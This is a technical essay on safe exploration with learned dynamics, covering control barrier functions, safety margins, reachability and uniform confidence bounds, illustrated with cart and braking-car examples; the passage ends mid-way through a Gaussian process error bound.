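# Safe exploration with learned dynamics: when confidence bounds are tight enough to keep a system inside a safe set

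## The argument in outline and the ideas it rests on

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn how its surroundings respond to it without doing damage in the process. It comes up in robotics, control engineering and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. The problem is hard because the agent needs data to predict which actions are harmless, but it has to act to get that data.

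*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which random exploratory actions would almost certainly crash. Most learning algorithms reach a good policy (a rule for choosing actions) only in the long run, with no guarantee about the policies they try before then. Engineers have often dealt with this by limiting the damage a failure could do. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) describes a helicopter with a trained pilot ready to take over by remote control, a car that practised power slides on an empty test track, and an aerobatic quadrotor that flew inside a safety net. Training in simulation also helps, but the simulator always differs somewhat from the machine, so a policy that works in simulation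 can fail on the machine.

A more ambitious line of work tries to prove that the agent will stay safe. The designer supplies some knowledge in advance, the agent tracks how wrong its learned model could be, and a rule blocks any action that might be dangerous given that error. The proofs must assume that the system responds smoothly. If its response jumps, a slight change of policy can produce drastically different behaviour, as Berkenkamp and colleagues point out, so measurements at one state would be no guide to neighbouring states. The proofs must also assume that exploration starts from a *safe seed*, meaning states, actions or a policy that the designer knows to be safe before any data arrive.

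### Dynamics, safe sets and Nagumo's condition

The *dynamics* of a system are the rule that gives its next state, or the rate at which its state changes, from its present state and the action taken. In continuous time the rule is dx/dt = f(x, u), where x is the state (for a drone, perhaps its height and vertical speed) and u is the action. In discrete time it is x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), where t counts steps. The designer usually knows part of f from physics, and the rest, such as air drag or the grip of tyres on an uneven road, is learned.

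The *safe set* is the set of states the system must stay within. A function h defines it as all x with h(x) ≥ 0, where h(x) = 0 on the boundary. The designer wants *forward invariance*, meaning that a trajectory starting in the set stays in it at all later times. The set must therefore exclude states from which a crash is unavoidable, such as that of a car travelling at full speed one metre from a wall, even though the crash has not happened yet.

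The Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo worked out in 1942 when a set has this property. His paper, which Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*, uses an older name for the property, "majorant to the right". A continuous trajectory can leave a set only by crossing its boundary, so only the boundary has to be checked. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the modern form of the condition, in which the safe set is forward invariant exactly when dh/dt ≥ 0 at every state where h(x) = 0. This means that a system on the boundary must be moving along it or back inside.

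Nagumo's condition guarantees safety only if the slope of h is nonzero on the boundary. Suppose a wall stands at x = 1 and we describe the safe side with h = (1 − x)³ instead of h = 1 − x. Both functions describe the same set, but the cubed one has zero slope at the wall, so dh/dt is zero there however fast the system is moving. The system can then satisfy Nagumo's condition and still pass through the wall. Ames and colleagues note that an earlier paper on control barrier functions relied on this requirement in its main proof without stating it.

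Solutions must also be unique. If dx/dt = 2√|x| and the safe set is x ≤ 0, a system at x = 0 has zero velocity and so passes the boundary test. It can stay there forever, but x = t² also solves the equation and leaves the set immediately. When f is merely continuous, Nagumo's boundary condition ensures only that some solution stays in the set. To conclude that every solution stays, he adds either a strict inequality on the boundary or a limit on how much f can differ between a point outside the set and the nearest point in it. Modern statements of the result, such as the one in *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021), assume uniqueness.

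### The barrier condition

Nagumo's condition is awkward to steer by, because it applies only at the boundary. A controller that followed it literally could run at full speed until the last instant. Requiring dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere in the set errs the other way: h could never fall, so the system could never come closer to the boundary than it was when it started. The modern barrier condition sits between the two:

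dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. A function h whose sign marks the safe set is a *barrier function* when this condition, kept at all times, makes the set forward invariant. It is a *control barrier function* when some available action can meet the condition at every state.

A system that obeys the condition must slow its approach to the boundary, because the right-hand side caps how fast h may fall and the cap shrinks with h. If α(h) = h, for example, h may fall at a rate of at most 1 when h = 1 and at most 0.1 when h = 0.1. The fastest permitted approach is then dh/dt = −h, whose solution is h(t) = h(0)e^(−t). A standard comparison argument shows that every trajectory obeying the inequality stays on or above that curve, so a system that starts strictly inside the set never reaches the boundary in finite time. On the boundary the cap is zero, which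 is Nagumo's condition again. Outside the set, −α(h) is positive, so h must rise and the system must move back toward the set. Ames and colleagues stress that this is useful in practice, because noise and modelling errors do push real systems out of the set.

Ames and colleagues report that if the safe set is closed and bounded, the slope of h does not vanish on its boundary, and at least one controller keeps the set invariant, then h is a control barrier function on that set for some choice of α. Under these assumptions, the condition does not rule out any set that a controller could keep invariant. A badly chosen α can still exclude safe controllers and restrict the system more than safety requires.

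In practice, the barrier condition serves as a *safety filter*. Another controller, such as a person or a half-trained learning algorithm, proposes an action. The filter passes the action unchanged if it satisfies the condition and otherwise substitutes the nearest action that does. When the dynamics have the form f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the action, the condition is a linear inequality in u, so a computer can find the nearest permitted action while the machine is running.

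### A cart and a wall

A cart moves along a track towards a wall at x = 1. Its velocity is

dx/dt = d + u,

where u, the commanded velocity, lies between −1 and 1, and d is a steady drift, as if the track were a slow conveyor belt. The true drift is 0.5, but a cart that has yet to learn its dynamics does not know this. (A real cart has momentum and cannot change speed at once. Leaving momentum out keeps the algebra to a line.) The barrier function is the distance to the wall, h = 1 − x, and α(h) = h.

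Suppose first that the controller does know d. Since h shrinks as x grows, dh/dt = −(d + u), and the barrier condition reads −(d + u) ≥ −h. Rearranged, this is the filter:

u ≤ h − d.

With d = 0.5 the limit tightens as the cart advances.

| Position x | Distance h | Largest permitted u | Velocity at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
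| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

Suppose the learning algorithm always outputs the maximum forward command, u = 1. Without a filter, the cart leaves x = 0 at velocity 1.5 and hits the wall after two thirds of a time unit. With the filter, its velocity equals its remaining distance to the wall, so its position is x(t) = 1 − e^(−t). It covers 63 per cent of the distance in one time unit and 95 per cent in three. As the cart approaches the wall, its velocity approaches zero and the command approaches −0.5, which cancels the drift and is within the cart's range. If the drift were greater than 1, no command could hold the cart at the wall.

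The calculations above used the true value of d. A controller that assumed zero drift would apply the filter u ≤ h. Under the same full-speed request, the cart would travel from x = 0 to the wall in about 1.1 time units and pass through it at velocity 0.5, even though the filter was working as designed.

### Confidence bounds, ignorance and noise

The remedy is to give the controller a range instead of a single value. A *confidence bound* is a limit on the learned model's error that holds with a stated probability, and its *half-width* is the largest error it allows in either direction. If the cart's estimated drift is 0.6, with a half-width of 0.2 at 95 per cent confidence, the true drift lies between 0.4 and 0.8 unless the bound fails, which should happen at most one time in twenty.

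The cart example has one unknown number, but in general the unknown is a function of state and action. The agent consults its bound at thousands of points, many of which it chose based on earlier data. A bound that holds with 95 per cent probability at any single point is too weak, because it is likely to fail at some of those thousands. The argument therefore relies on a *uniform bound*, one that holds for all states, actions and times simultaneously. Berkenkamp and colleagues define this formally. After n measurements, the model supplies a prediction μ_n and a measure of uncertainty σ_n at every state and action. The model is *calibrated* if there are multipliers β_n such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics differ from μ_n by no more than β_n σ_n at every state, for every action and after any number of measurements. The probability that the bound ever fails, at any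 state or action, is therefore at most the small number δ.

More data should narrow such a bound, but only the part of its width that comes from uncertainty about a fixed quantity. Suppose the cart has a velocity sensor whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.2. Subtracting the command from each reading gives a noisy estimate of the drift. One reading gives the drift to within about 0.4 at 95 per cent confidence, and the average of a hundred independent readings gives it to within about 0.04. More readings do not reduce the sensor's randomness, so the next one will still scatter by 0.2.

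Randomness in the motion itself is harder to handle. If gusts of wind pushed the cart, the agent could learn the average push to any accuracy but still couldn't predict the next gust, so the filter would always have to leave a margin for gusts. Berkenkamp and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the dynamics are deterministic and only the measurements are noisy. This strong assumption, common in the literature, lets the error bound shrink towards zero, in principle, wherever the agent can measure often enough.

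### The argument in five steps

With these pieces the argument for safe exploration runs as follows.

1. The designer has a barrier function that is valid for the true system, and at every state the best available action beats the barrier condition by at least a margin ε.
2. The learned model comes with a uniform bound on its error.
3. A safety filter allows only those actions that satisfy the barrier condition for every model within the bound.
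4. At every state the system reaches, at least one action passes the filter.
5. The data that the system gathers under the filter tighten the bound.

If the true dynamics are one of the models within the bound, then an action that is safe for all of those models is safe for the true system. As long as the filter can always find such an action, the system stays in the safe set for the whole run unless the bound is wrong, which happens with probability δ. This argument doesn't require the learned model to be accurate. Even a very poor model would suffice if its bound were wide enough to contain the true dynamics and the filter could still find an action that is safe for every model within it.

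That proviso is hard to meet. The filter has to judge each action by the worst model within the bound, so a wider bound rules out more actions, and a wide enough bound rules out all of them. The margin ε determines how much of this pessimism the design can tolerate. Narrowing the bound takes data, which can come only from actions the filter already allows. The proof therefore still contains the circularity the problem began with, and whether the agent can escape it depends on how wide the bound is initially, how large the margin is, and how much the allowed actions reveal about the dynamics.

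Fisac and colleagues describe choosing bounds on the model's error as a difficult trade-off for the designer. Wide bounds shrink the region in which the system may operate and leave the learning algorithm little freedom. If the bounds are too tight, the safety proof no longer applies to the real machine.

### Early forms

Fisac and colleagues date the first proposals for safe learning to around 2000. In one, the agent learned only to switch between controllers that engineers had already designed to be safe, which gave solid guarantees but left very little room to discover anything. A later approach used a learned model to improve performance but enforced safety with a fixed model chosen in advance. Collecting more data therefore cannot enlarge the region the system may use, and the safety guarantee is only as reliable as the fixed model.

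In 2014, Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues used the learned error bound itself to determine the safe set in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*. They treated the unknown part of the dynamics as a drift that depends on the state and, as in the cart example, is deterministic. They estimated it with a *Gaussian process*, a regression method that uses a kernel, a measure of how similar inputs are, to return a prediction and an uncertainty at every input. The range of possible drifts at each state was the prediction plus or minus two or three standard deviations. They computed the safe set by solving a game against an opponent who picks the worst drift in that range. The learning algorithm could act freely inside the set, but a computed safe action took over at the boundary. They recomputed the range and the safe set after each batch of data.

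Two standard deviations cover about 95 per cent of cases at one state, which is weaker than a uniform bound that holds at every state at once. In case the predicted range is wrong somewhere, the paper adds a check during operation. Whenever the measured drift comes close to the edge of the range, the controller shrinks the region in which the system may move freely. The team tested this on a quadrotor flying up and down in a room. In one test, they deliberately set the initial range of drifts ten times narrower than in an earlier flight. The quadrotor hit the ground twice without the check. With the check, it immediately retreated to the states its model rated safest and stayed there until it could compute a better model. The test is good evidence that a wrong bound can make real hardware crash, but it is weaker evidence for the theory, because the measured drift was already outside the predicted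 range and the conditions of the paper's safety result did not hold. The paper describes the retreat as the system's best effort given the information it had.

*Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016) brought in the uniform bound. It replaced the barrier function with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at a resting point and positive elsewhere. If this quantity falls along every trajectory in a region bounded by one of its level curves, the system stays in that region and settles at the resting point. This requirement is stricter than the barrier condition because the system can never move to a higher level than its current one. The algorithm starts from a small region that the designer knows to be safe and measures the dynamics at the most uncertain state within it.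 It then finds the largest region in which the Lyapunov function falls even under the most pessimistic interpretation of the data, and repeats the process from that region.

They tested the method on a simulated pendulum balanced upright, whose motor was too weak to right it once it leaned more than 30 degrees. The designer's model ignored friction and underestimated the mass by a third, so the safe region computed from it included states from which the real pendulum would fall. After 100 measurements, the learned region was entirely inside the true one. However, the proof multiplies the model's uncertainty by a factor that grows as data accumulate, while the simulation held that factor at 2. The proof also assumes that the system can be driven to whichever state the algorithm picks without leaving the safe region.

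Both groups had extended their work by 2017. Fisac and colleagues treated the game-based method more fully and added new quadrotor flights. Berkenkamp and colleagues moved to discrete time, where the Lyapunov function has to fall at each step, and let the agent improve its policy as the region grew. In 2018, *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* applied the same reasoning to controllers that plan several steps ahead. It puts confidence bounds around whole predicted trajectories and requires each plan to end in a set already known to be safe, so that a safe continuation always exists.

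Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025) give the version closest to the five steps above in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*. They assume a control barrier function with a positive margin, bound the error of a Gaussian process model, and filter actions by the lowest value of dh/dt that the bound permits. They observe that most earlier methods assume the model's uncertainty is small enough for the filter always to find an action. Their method starts with no measurements. When no action passes the filter, the system explores to make one available again before it reaches the boundary.

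## Where the barrier comes from and what its margin buys

The argument begins with a barrier function that is valid for the true system. Its validity depends on how the system responds to actions, so a designer who does not know the dynamics cannot check it. In *Learning a Better Control Barrier Function Under Uncertain Dynamics*, Dai, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2023) treat a valid barrier and an accurate model as two separate strong assumptions. They note that some earlier work learned the dynamics but assumed the barrier was correct.

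Designers usually build the barrier from an approximate model and assume that it also works for the real machine. *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Choi et al., 2022) makes this its Assumption 1 and describes it as standard in the field. The assumption can hold even if the model is wrong about the effect of every action, as long as some action meets the barrier condition on the true system. The learning algorithm then has to find that action.

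*Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* (Taylor, Singletary and colleagues, 2019) relies on this assumption in a simulated Segway experiment, using a barrier that limits how far and how fast the machine tips. When the Segway's mass and electrical parameters differed by up to 15 per cent from the values the controller used, the safety filter could no longer keep it safe. To fix this, the researchers kept the same barrier and learned a correction to the predicted dh/dt from repeated runs. This is reasonable evidence that a barrier can remain valid despite moderate errors in the model it came from. But the experiment did not test larger errors, and the assumption is most doubtful when the actions are much weaker than the designer believed.

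### A car that cannot stop

Suppose a car is heading for a stationary obstacle. Its state is the gap z, in metres, and its speed v, in metres per second. The controller chooses the acceleration u, between −8 and 8 m/s², where −8 is hard braking on a dry road. The dynamics are

dz/dt = −v and dv/dt = u.

*Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) uses this kind of system to show why the obvious barrier, h = z, fails even though it stays positive until a collision. The rate of change of h is −v, which does not contain u, so the controller cannot affect whether the barrier condition holds at a given state. The controller also cannot keep the set z ≥ 0 invariant. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and one metre from the obstacle, h is positive, but even under full braking the car hits the obstacle a twentieth of a second later at 19.6 m/s.

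A valid barrier subtracts the distance the car needs to stop. When the car is moving forwards,

h = z − v²/(2b),

where b is the strongest available braking. With b = 8, the car at 20 m/s needs 25 metres, so at a gap of one metre h is −24. The fastest it may safely travel at that gap is 4 m/s.

| Speed (m/s) | Stopping distance, b = 8 (m) | Stopping distance, b = 4 (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
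| 10 | 6.25 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 25 | 50 |
| 30 | 56.25 | 112.5 |

The new barrier depends on the speed, so its rate of change, dh/dt = −v − vu/b, depends on the action. Full braking (u = −b) makes this rate zero, which meets the barrier condition everywhere in the set.

The *relative degree* of h is the number of times one must differentiate it before the action appears. It is two for the gap and, while the car is moving, one for the stopping-distance barrier. The barrier condition in its basic form needs a relative degree of one. Ames and colleagues describe another remedy, the exponential barrier, which keeps h = z and puts a lower limit on its second derivative instead:

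d²h/dt² ≥ −a₁h − a₂ dh/dt.

The constants a₁ and a₂ must suit the starting state, because a car that is already approaching too fast for them gets no guarantee. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) simulates an object approaching a wall at 25 m/s from 2, 5, 7 and 10 metres and classes only the last start as safe. Its exponential barrier guarantees safety only within a subset of the original safe set. Even from 10 metres, stopping in time takes a constant deceleration of 31 m/s², about three times gravity. The method solves the relative-degree problem, but it can't keep the car safe if the brakes are too weak to provide the deceleration needed.

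### What the designer has to know

Relative degree is the main structural knowledge behind Assumption 1. Castañeda and colleagues write that many systems meet the assumption if the designer knows their degree of actuation. Taylor and colleagues make a similar assumption, that any barrier valid for the model is valid for the true system. They explain it as equality of relative degree, which follows if the real system keeps the model's actuation capability. Dai and colleagues point out that designers can often get the relative degree from first principles. For example, a force changes a car's speed directly and its position only through the speed, whatever the car weighs.

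Some methods assume little more than this. *Probabilistic Safety Constraints for Learned High Relative Degree System Dynamics* (Khojasteh, Dhiman and colleagues, 2020) gives the controller of a simulated pendulum the relative degree, which is two, and the form of the equations, f(x) + g(x)u, but neither f nor g. The form itself is useful because, if the response is linear in a single action, the responses to two different actions at one state determine the response to every other action there, apart from measurement noise.

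The designer also needs to know where model errors enter the dynamics. *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) assumes that the error and the action first appear in the same derivative of h. For the car with h = z, an error in the brake model meets this assumption because it changes the acceleration, but a moving road surface violates it because it changes the gap directly, before the brakes can affect it.

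None of this settles whether the action is strong enough. Castañeda and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues both define a control barrier function using the best action among all real numbers. Under that definition, the stopping-distance barrier designed for b = 8 is valid on any road, because a car with unlimited brakes can always brake harder. Suppose the road is wet and the true limit is 4. At 20 m/s and a gap of 25 metres, the barrier puts the car exactly on the boundary of the safe set, where dh/dt must be at least zero. Even under full braking, dh/dt is −10, and the car hits the obstacle at 14 m/s. The relative degree is the same on wet and dry roads, so checking it would not have revealed the problem.

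The pendulum example has the same weakness. The pendulum must stay out of a range of angles, and holding it still at the edge of that range takes a torque of about 9.2 in the simulation's units. The simulation draws its proposed torques from −20 to 20. If the motor were limited to a torque of 5, the system would have the same relative degree, but the pendulum would fall into the forbidden range.

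Researchers are aware of this gap. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) first treats cruise control with unlimited wheel force and then adds realistic limits. Cohen and Belta (2023), in *Safe exploration in model-based reinforcement learning using control barrier functions*, require that the action's effect on the barrier does not vanish near the boundary, and warn that their controller's commands may in practice exceed the actuators' limits. So for a machine with limited actuators, Assumption 1 needs a condition on the relative degree and a lower limit on the strength of the actions.

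### The largest safe set

*Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) divides states into unsafe ones, irrecoverable ones (such as the car at 20 m/s with one metre to go) and those from which some controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The last group is the *maximal safe set*, also called the viability kernel, and it contains the safe set of any valid barrier.

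Reachability analysis computes this set by working backwards from failure. A computer starts with all collision-free states on a grid, removes any state from which every available action leads out of the set within a short time step, and repeats this until no more states are removed. In practice, it usually computes a value function V(x), which for the car is the smallest future gap under the best possible control. The maximal safe set is all x with V(x) ≥ 0, as *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) sets out. The best control for a car in danger is full braking, so V is z − v²/(2b), which is the stopping-distance barrier.

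The difficulty is that the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) explains. With 100 grid points per variable, the car needs ten thousand cells for its two variables, and the Segway needs a hundred million for its four. The simulated quadrotor of Capone and colleagues has ten variables and would need 10²⁰ cells. *A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability* (2018) puts the practical limit at about five dimensions. Neural networks can approximate V in higher dimensions, but their errors need a separate check.

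Another method takes less computation and starts from an evasive manoeuvre. Ames and colleagues define h(x) as the lowest clearance the system would reach if it began the manoeuvre at x and never stopped. The safe set contains every state from which the manoeuvre works, so its size depends on how good the manoeuvre is. If a car can brake at 8 m/s² but its manoeuvre brakes at only 4, the barrier is still valid but requires twice the necessary gap. Such a manoeuvre can serve as a *backup controller*, a policy known in advance to keep the system safe when it starts from the states where it is used. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) enlarges the set around such a controller by searching for polynomials that certify more states as safe. On a system like the car, the larger set let the main controller run for longer before the filter intervened.

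All these computations take the dynamics as input, so they can't by themselves produce a barrier for an unknown system. If a car's model gets the brakes wrong, reachability analysis will find the largest safe set for the modeled car rather than the real one. In low dimensions, the set can be recomputed whenever the model changes, as Akametalu and colleagues did with their quadrotor. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that a robot discovering its surroundings would strictly need a new solution after every sensor update.

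### The margin

A barrier that is only just valid leaves no room for error in the learned model. Capone and colleagues therefore make a stronger assumption, their Assumption 2.6. For a suitable α and some number ε > 0, at least one available action at every state must achieve

dh/dt ≥ −α(h) + ε.

The *margin* ε describes what the best action can do on the true system, whether or not the controller can identify that action.

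In the cart-and-wall example, h is the distance to the wall, the true drift is 0.5 and α(h) = h. The safest action is full reverse, u = −1, which gives dh/dt = −(0.5 − 1) = 0.5 at every position. At the wall h is zero, so the condition is 0.5 ≥ ε. The condition is easier to meet farther from the wall, so the margin over the safe set is ε = 0.5. With a drift of 0.9 the margin would be 0.1, and with a drift above 1 there would be none.

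In any system, no choice of α can raise ε above the smallest value that the best dh/dt takes on the boundary, because α(0) = 0. The value of ε also depends on the units of h. Measuring the cart's distance in centimetres instead of metres would multiply ε by 100 without making the cart any safer.

Capone and colleagues say that their assumption is not very conservative once a control barrier function exists. This is true under their definition, which requires the best action to satisfy the barrier condition with strict inequality at every state. If the safe set is closed and bounded and the dynamics are continuous, the margin then has a positive minimum over the set. But the more common definition also allows equality, and with some familiar barriers, equality is the best any action can achieve at some states. The stopping-distance barrier has zero margin because full braking gives dh/dt =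 0 and no action does better. The Segway barrier of Taylor and colleagues also has zero margin, because dh/dt is zero whatever the motor does when the machine is momentarily still at its greatest permitted tilt.

For most machines with momentum, a positive margin means giving up part of the maximal safe set. Consider a state on the boundary of that set that does not touch an obstacle. If some action moved the system strictly inwards from there, it would also bring the system in from states just outside, and those states would then be safe and belong in the set. So no such action exists, and the margin at that state is zero. The cart is an exception because the boundary of its safe set is the wall itself.

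For cruise control, Capone and colleagues use the barrier h = z − 1.8v, which *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) takes from the "half the speedometer" rule of keeping a gap in metres of at least half the speed in km/h. For our car approaching a stationary obstacle, dh/dt = −v − 1.8u, and full braking at 8 m/s² gives 14.4 − v. If the car never exceeds 10 m/s, the margin is 4.4. That margin requires the car to stay at least 18 metres away at 10 m/s, although it could stop in 6.25. Above 14.4 m/s the barrier isn't valid, since h falls even under full braking. A car travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 36 metres could still stop in time, but it would leave the set h ≥ 0 while braking.

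### Two things the margin is not

Shrinking the safe set does not create a margin, because the margin ε is a rate. It measures how much faster than necessary the best action can move the system away from danger. If a designer moves the car's stopping line two metres back from the obstacle, replacing h with h − 2, full braking still gives dh/dt = 0 on the new boundary, so ε remains zero. The two metres do help against small errors. If the brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 8, the buffer makes up the difference at speeds up to about 5.7 m/s. At 20 m/s, however, the car starts braking 27 metres away and hits the obstacle at 13.6 m/s, because the extra stopping distance grows with the square of the speed while the buffer stays fixed.

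*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* shows that a system whose filter ignores a bounded disturbance will settle in a somewhat larger set than the designer intended. In its cruise-control example with α(h) = κh, an unmodelled slope can push h below zero by up to 1.8g/κ times the size of the slope. With κ = 1 and a slope of 5 per cent, the car may come about 0.9 metres closer than the rule permits. The cart whose controller assumes zero drift behaves in the same way and comes to rest half a unit beyond the wall. Such a result limits how far the system strays, but it does not prevent a collision if the boundary is a wall. A positive margin lets the filter require a higher dh/dt than would be necessary if its model were exact, so the system can tolerate some model error without crossing the boundary.

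### Can the designer know the margin?

The margin depends on the true dynamics, which the agent has yet to learn. For the cart, it equals 1 − d, where d is the drift. If the data place d between 0.2 and 1.2, the margin lies between −0.2 and 0.8, so full reverse might not hold the cart at the wall. If the data narrow d to between 0.4 and 0.8, they confirm a margin of at least 0.2. The assumption of a positive margin matters most before the data can confirm it, because it guarantees that a safe action exists for the agent to find.

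Confirmation is harder when the dynamics vary from state to state. The boundary limits the margin, and a safety filter keeps the system away from the boundary or slows its approach. The agent may therefore have the least data about the states that matter most for ε, and must rely on the smoothness of the dynamics to extrapolate from measurements elsewhere.

The simplest response is conservative design, building the barrier for the weakest actions that the designer considers plausible. If the brakes might deliver anything between 4 and 8 m/s², a stopping-distance barrier with b = 4 is valid throughout that range. At 20 m/s, it requires 25 metres more stopping distance than a barrier with b = 8. Its validity depends on the figure of 4, which has to come from engineering knowledge, and it still has zero margin when the car is at rest against the obstacle.

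Capone and colleagues concede that Assumption 2.6 can seem strict and offer several ways to relax it. For example, the barrier need only be valid in the part of the safe set that the system visits. The "half the speedometer" rule therefore works for a car that stays below 14.4 m/s, but the designer must ensure that the car stays below that speed.

Another reply is to begin with a region that is easy to control and enlarge it as data arrive. Suppose the car starts with a speed limit of 5 m/s and the barrier z − 1.8v. Even with brakes of 4 m/s², full braking gives dh/dt of at least 7.2 − 5 = 2.2, so the margin is positive across the whole plausible range. Once measurements show that the brakes deliver 8 m/s², the designer can raise the limit to 10 m/s and still have a margin of 4.4. This seems the most convincing of the replies, because it requires prior knowledge only about a small region.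 However, the region is easy to control because of its lower speeds, and shrinking it without lowering the speeds on its boundary would not have increased the margin.

The last proposal is to take several barriers that might be valid and require each action to satisfy all of their conditions. If one of the barriers is valid, any such action satisfies its condition. However, an invalid barrier may have states where no action satisfies its condition, and the filter then rejects every action even though a safe one exists.

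Dai and colleagues automate the enlargement by training a neural network to learn the difference between a conservative handmade barrier and a less restrictive one. They assume that the handmade barrier's safe set lies inside the true safe set. They report that the method worked in simulations of a wheeled robot, a two-jointed arm and a system like the car. But the training data include both safe and unsafe interactions, so the method is better suited to a simulator than to a machine that must never fail.

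## Error bounds that hold while the agent chooses its own data

The filter needs a uniform bound on the learned model's error to find the safe action that a positive margin guarantees. Textbook confidence intervals don't provide this bound because they are designed for estimating one quantity from a fixed number of measurements chosen in advance. An exploring agent chooses each measurement based on earlier ones and may act on its estimate at any time.

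Choosing data in this way can bias even a simple average. Suppose the cart's true drift towards the wall is 0.5 and its sensor errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2. A cautious controller takes one reading and, if it is above 0.5, takes another to check it and averages the two. Each reading is correct on average, but the final estimate averages 0.46 because the second reading tends to lower estimates that are too high, and the controller never rechecks those that are too low. The controller therefore tends to underestimate the drift towards the wall.

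Repeated checking causes a separate problem. If a controller recalculates the textbook 95 per cent interval after every reading indefinitely, the law of the iterated logarithm implies that, with probability 1, the interval will exclude the true drift at some point.

### What a per-step guarantee is worth

A controller that updates 100 times a second takes 1,000 steps in ten seconds. If a bound held with 95 per cent probability at each step, and the steps were independent, it would hold at all 1,000 with probability 0.95^1000, or about 5 × 10⁻²³.

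Real steps are not independent. A model that is wrong about the brakes now will probably still be wrong a moment later, so failures cluster and the chance of a run without any is higher than this figure. But a designer who doesn't know how the failures cluster can only add up their probabilities, which is called the union bound. At 5 per cent a step, the sum reaches 100 per cent after 20 steps, and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

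*Control Barriers in Bayesian Learning of System Dynamics*, by Dhiman, Khojasteh and colleagues (2020), gives a per-step guarantee of this kind. The designer picks a probability, and after each control update the controller must satisfy the barrier condition with at least that probability until the next update. At 99 per cent and ten updates a second, the union bound gives no assurance beyond ten seconds.

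The obvious fix is to make each step more reliable. For 95 per cent confidence over 1,000 steps, the failure rate must be at most 0.05/1,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ a step, which widens a Gaussian interval from 1.96 to about 4.06 standard deviations. A million steps would need about 5.45, so covering 1,000 times as many steps widens the interval by only about a third.

The union bound covers only a finite list of checks, but states and actions are continuous. A designer can check a fine grid and use smoothness to bound the error between grid points. For an endless run, the designer can allow ever smaller failure probabilities at later steps. Neither method removes the bias from adaptive measurement, because the union bound assumes that each interval is already valid.

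### The bound for linear models

The solution comes from the theory of bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and sees only the noisy result of that choice. Suppose each measurement has the form

y_s = θ·z_s + ε_s,

where z_s is a known list of features of the state and action, θ is an unknown list of coefficients and ε_s is noise. For the cart, once the controller has subtracted its own command, z_s is always 1 and θ is the drift. The agent may use all earlier data to choose z_s. The noise must average zero given everything that came before, and its tails must be no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. This last property is called *sub-Gaussian*, and errors that never exceed R in size have it.

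The weighted sum of the errors, S_N = Σ ε_s z_s, is a *martingale*, a running total whose next change averages zero given the past. This holds even when the agent chooses its own data, because it fixes z_s before the error ε_s occurs. In the example with the repeat reading, the sum of the errors averages zero. The bias appears only when we divide by the number of readings, which depends on the errors.

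The bound therefore controls the sum and the amount of data together. Let V_N = λI + Σ z_s z_sᵀ, a matrix that records how much data the agent has in each direction, where λ is a small positive constant called the regulariser. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári proved in 2011 that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the inequality

S_Nᵀ V_N⁻¹ S_N ≤ 2R² log(√det(V_N/λ) / δ)

holds for every N simultaneously. Such a result is *self-normalised*, because it measures the accumulated noise against a quantity computed from the same data. If B is a known limit on the length of θ, the prediction error at any z is at most

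(√λ B + R √(2 log(√det(V_N/λ) / δ))) × √(zᵀ V_N⁻¹ z).

This holds for all z as well as all N, because the bound limits the error in θ itself and every prediction uses the same θ.

Letting the agent choose its own data makes the bounds moderately wider. The table compares half-widths for the cart with R = 0.2, λ = 0.04 and δ = 0.05. It assumes the designer knows the drift is at most 1 in either direction, so B = 1.

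| Readings | Textbook 95% half-width, one fixed moment | Half-width valid at all times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.011 |

The bound that holds at all times is two to three times as wide, but it remains valid whatever rule the controller uses to decide when to measure, stop or act. After 100 readings, increasing confidence by reducing δ from 5 per cent to one in a million widens the bound by only about half.

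### The Gaussian process version

Air drag and tyre grip are rarely linear in features that a designer can list beforehand. A Gaussian process covers curved functions by using, in effect, infinitely many features. Its prediction at an input x, meaning a state and action together, is μ_N(x), with standard deviation σ_N(x). Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved the form of the bound that much of the safe-learning literature uses. Their multiplier β_N makes the model calibrated, so that with probability at least 1 − δ, for all inputs and all N,

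|f(x) − μ_N(x)| ≤ β_N σ_N(x), with

β_N = B + σ_noise √(2(γ_N + 1 + log(1/δ))).

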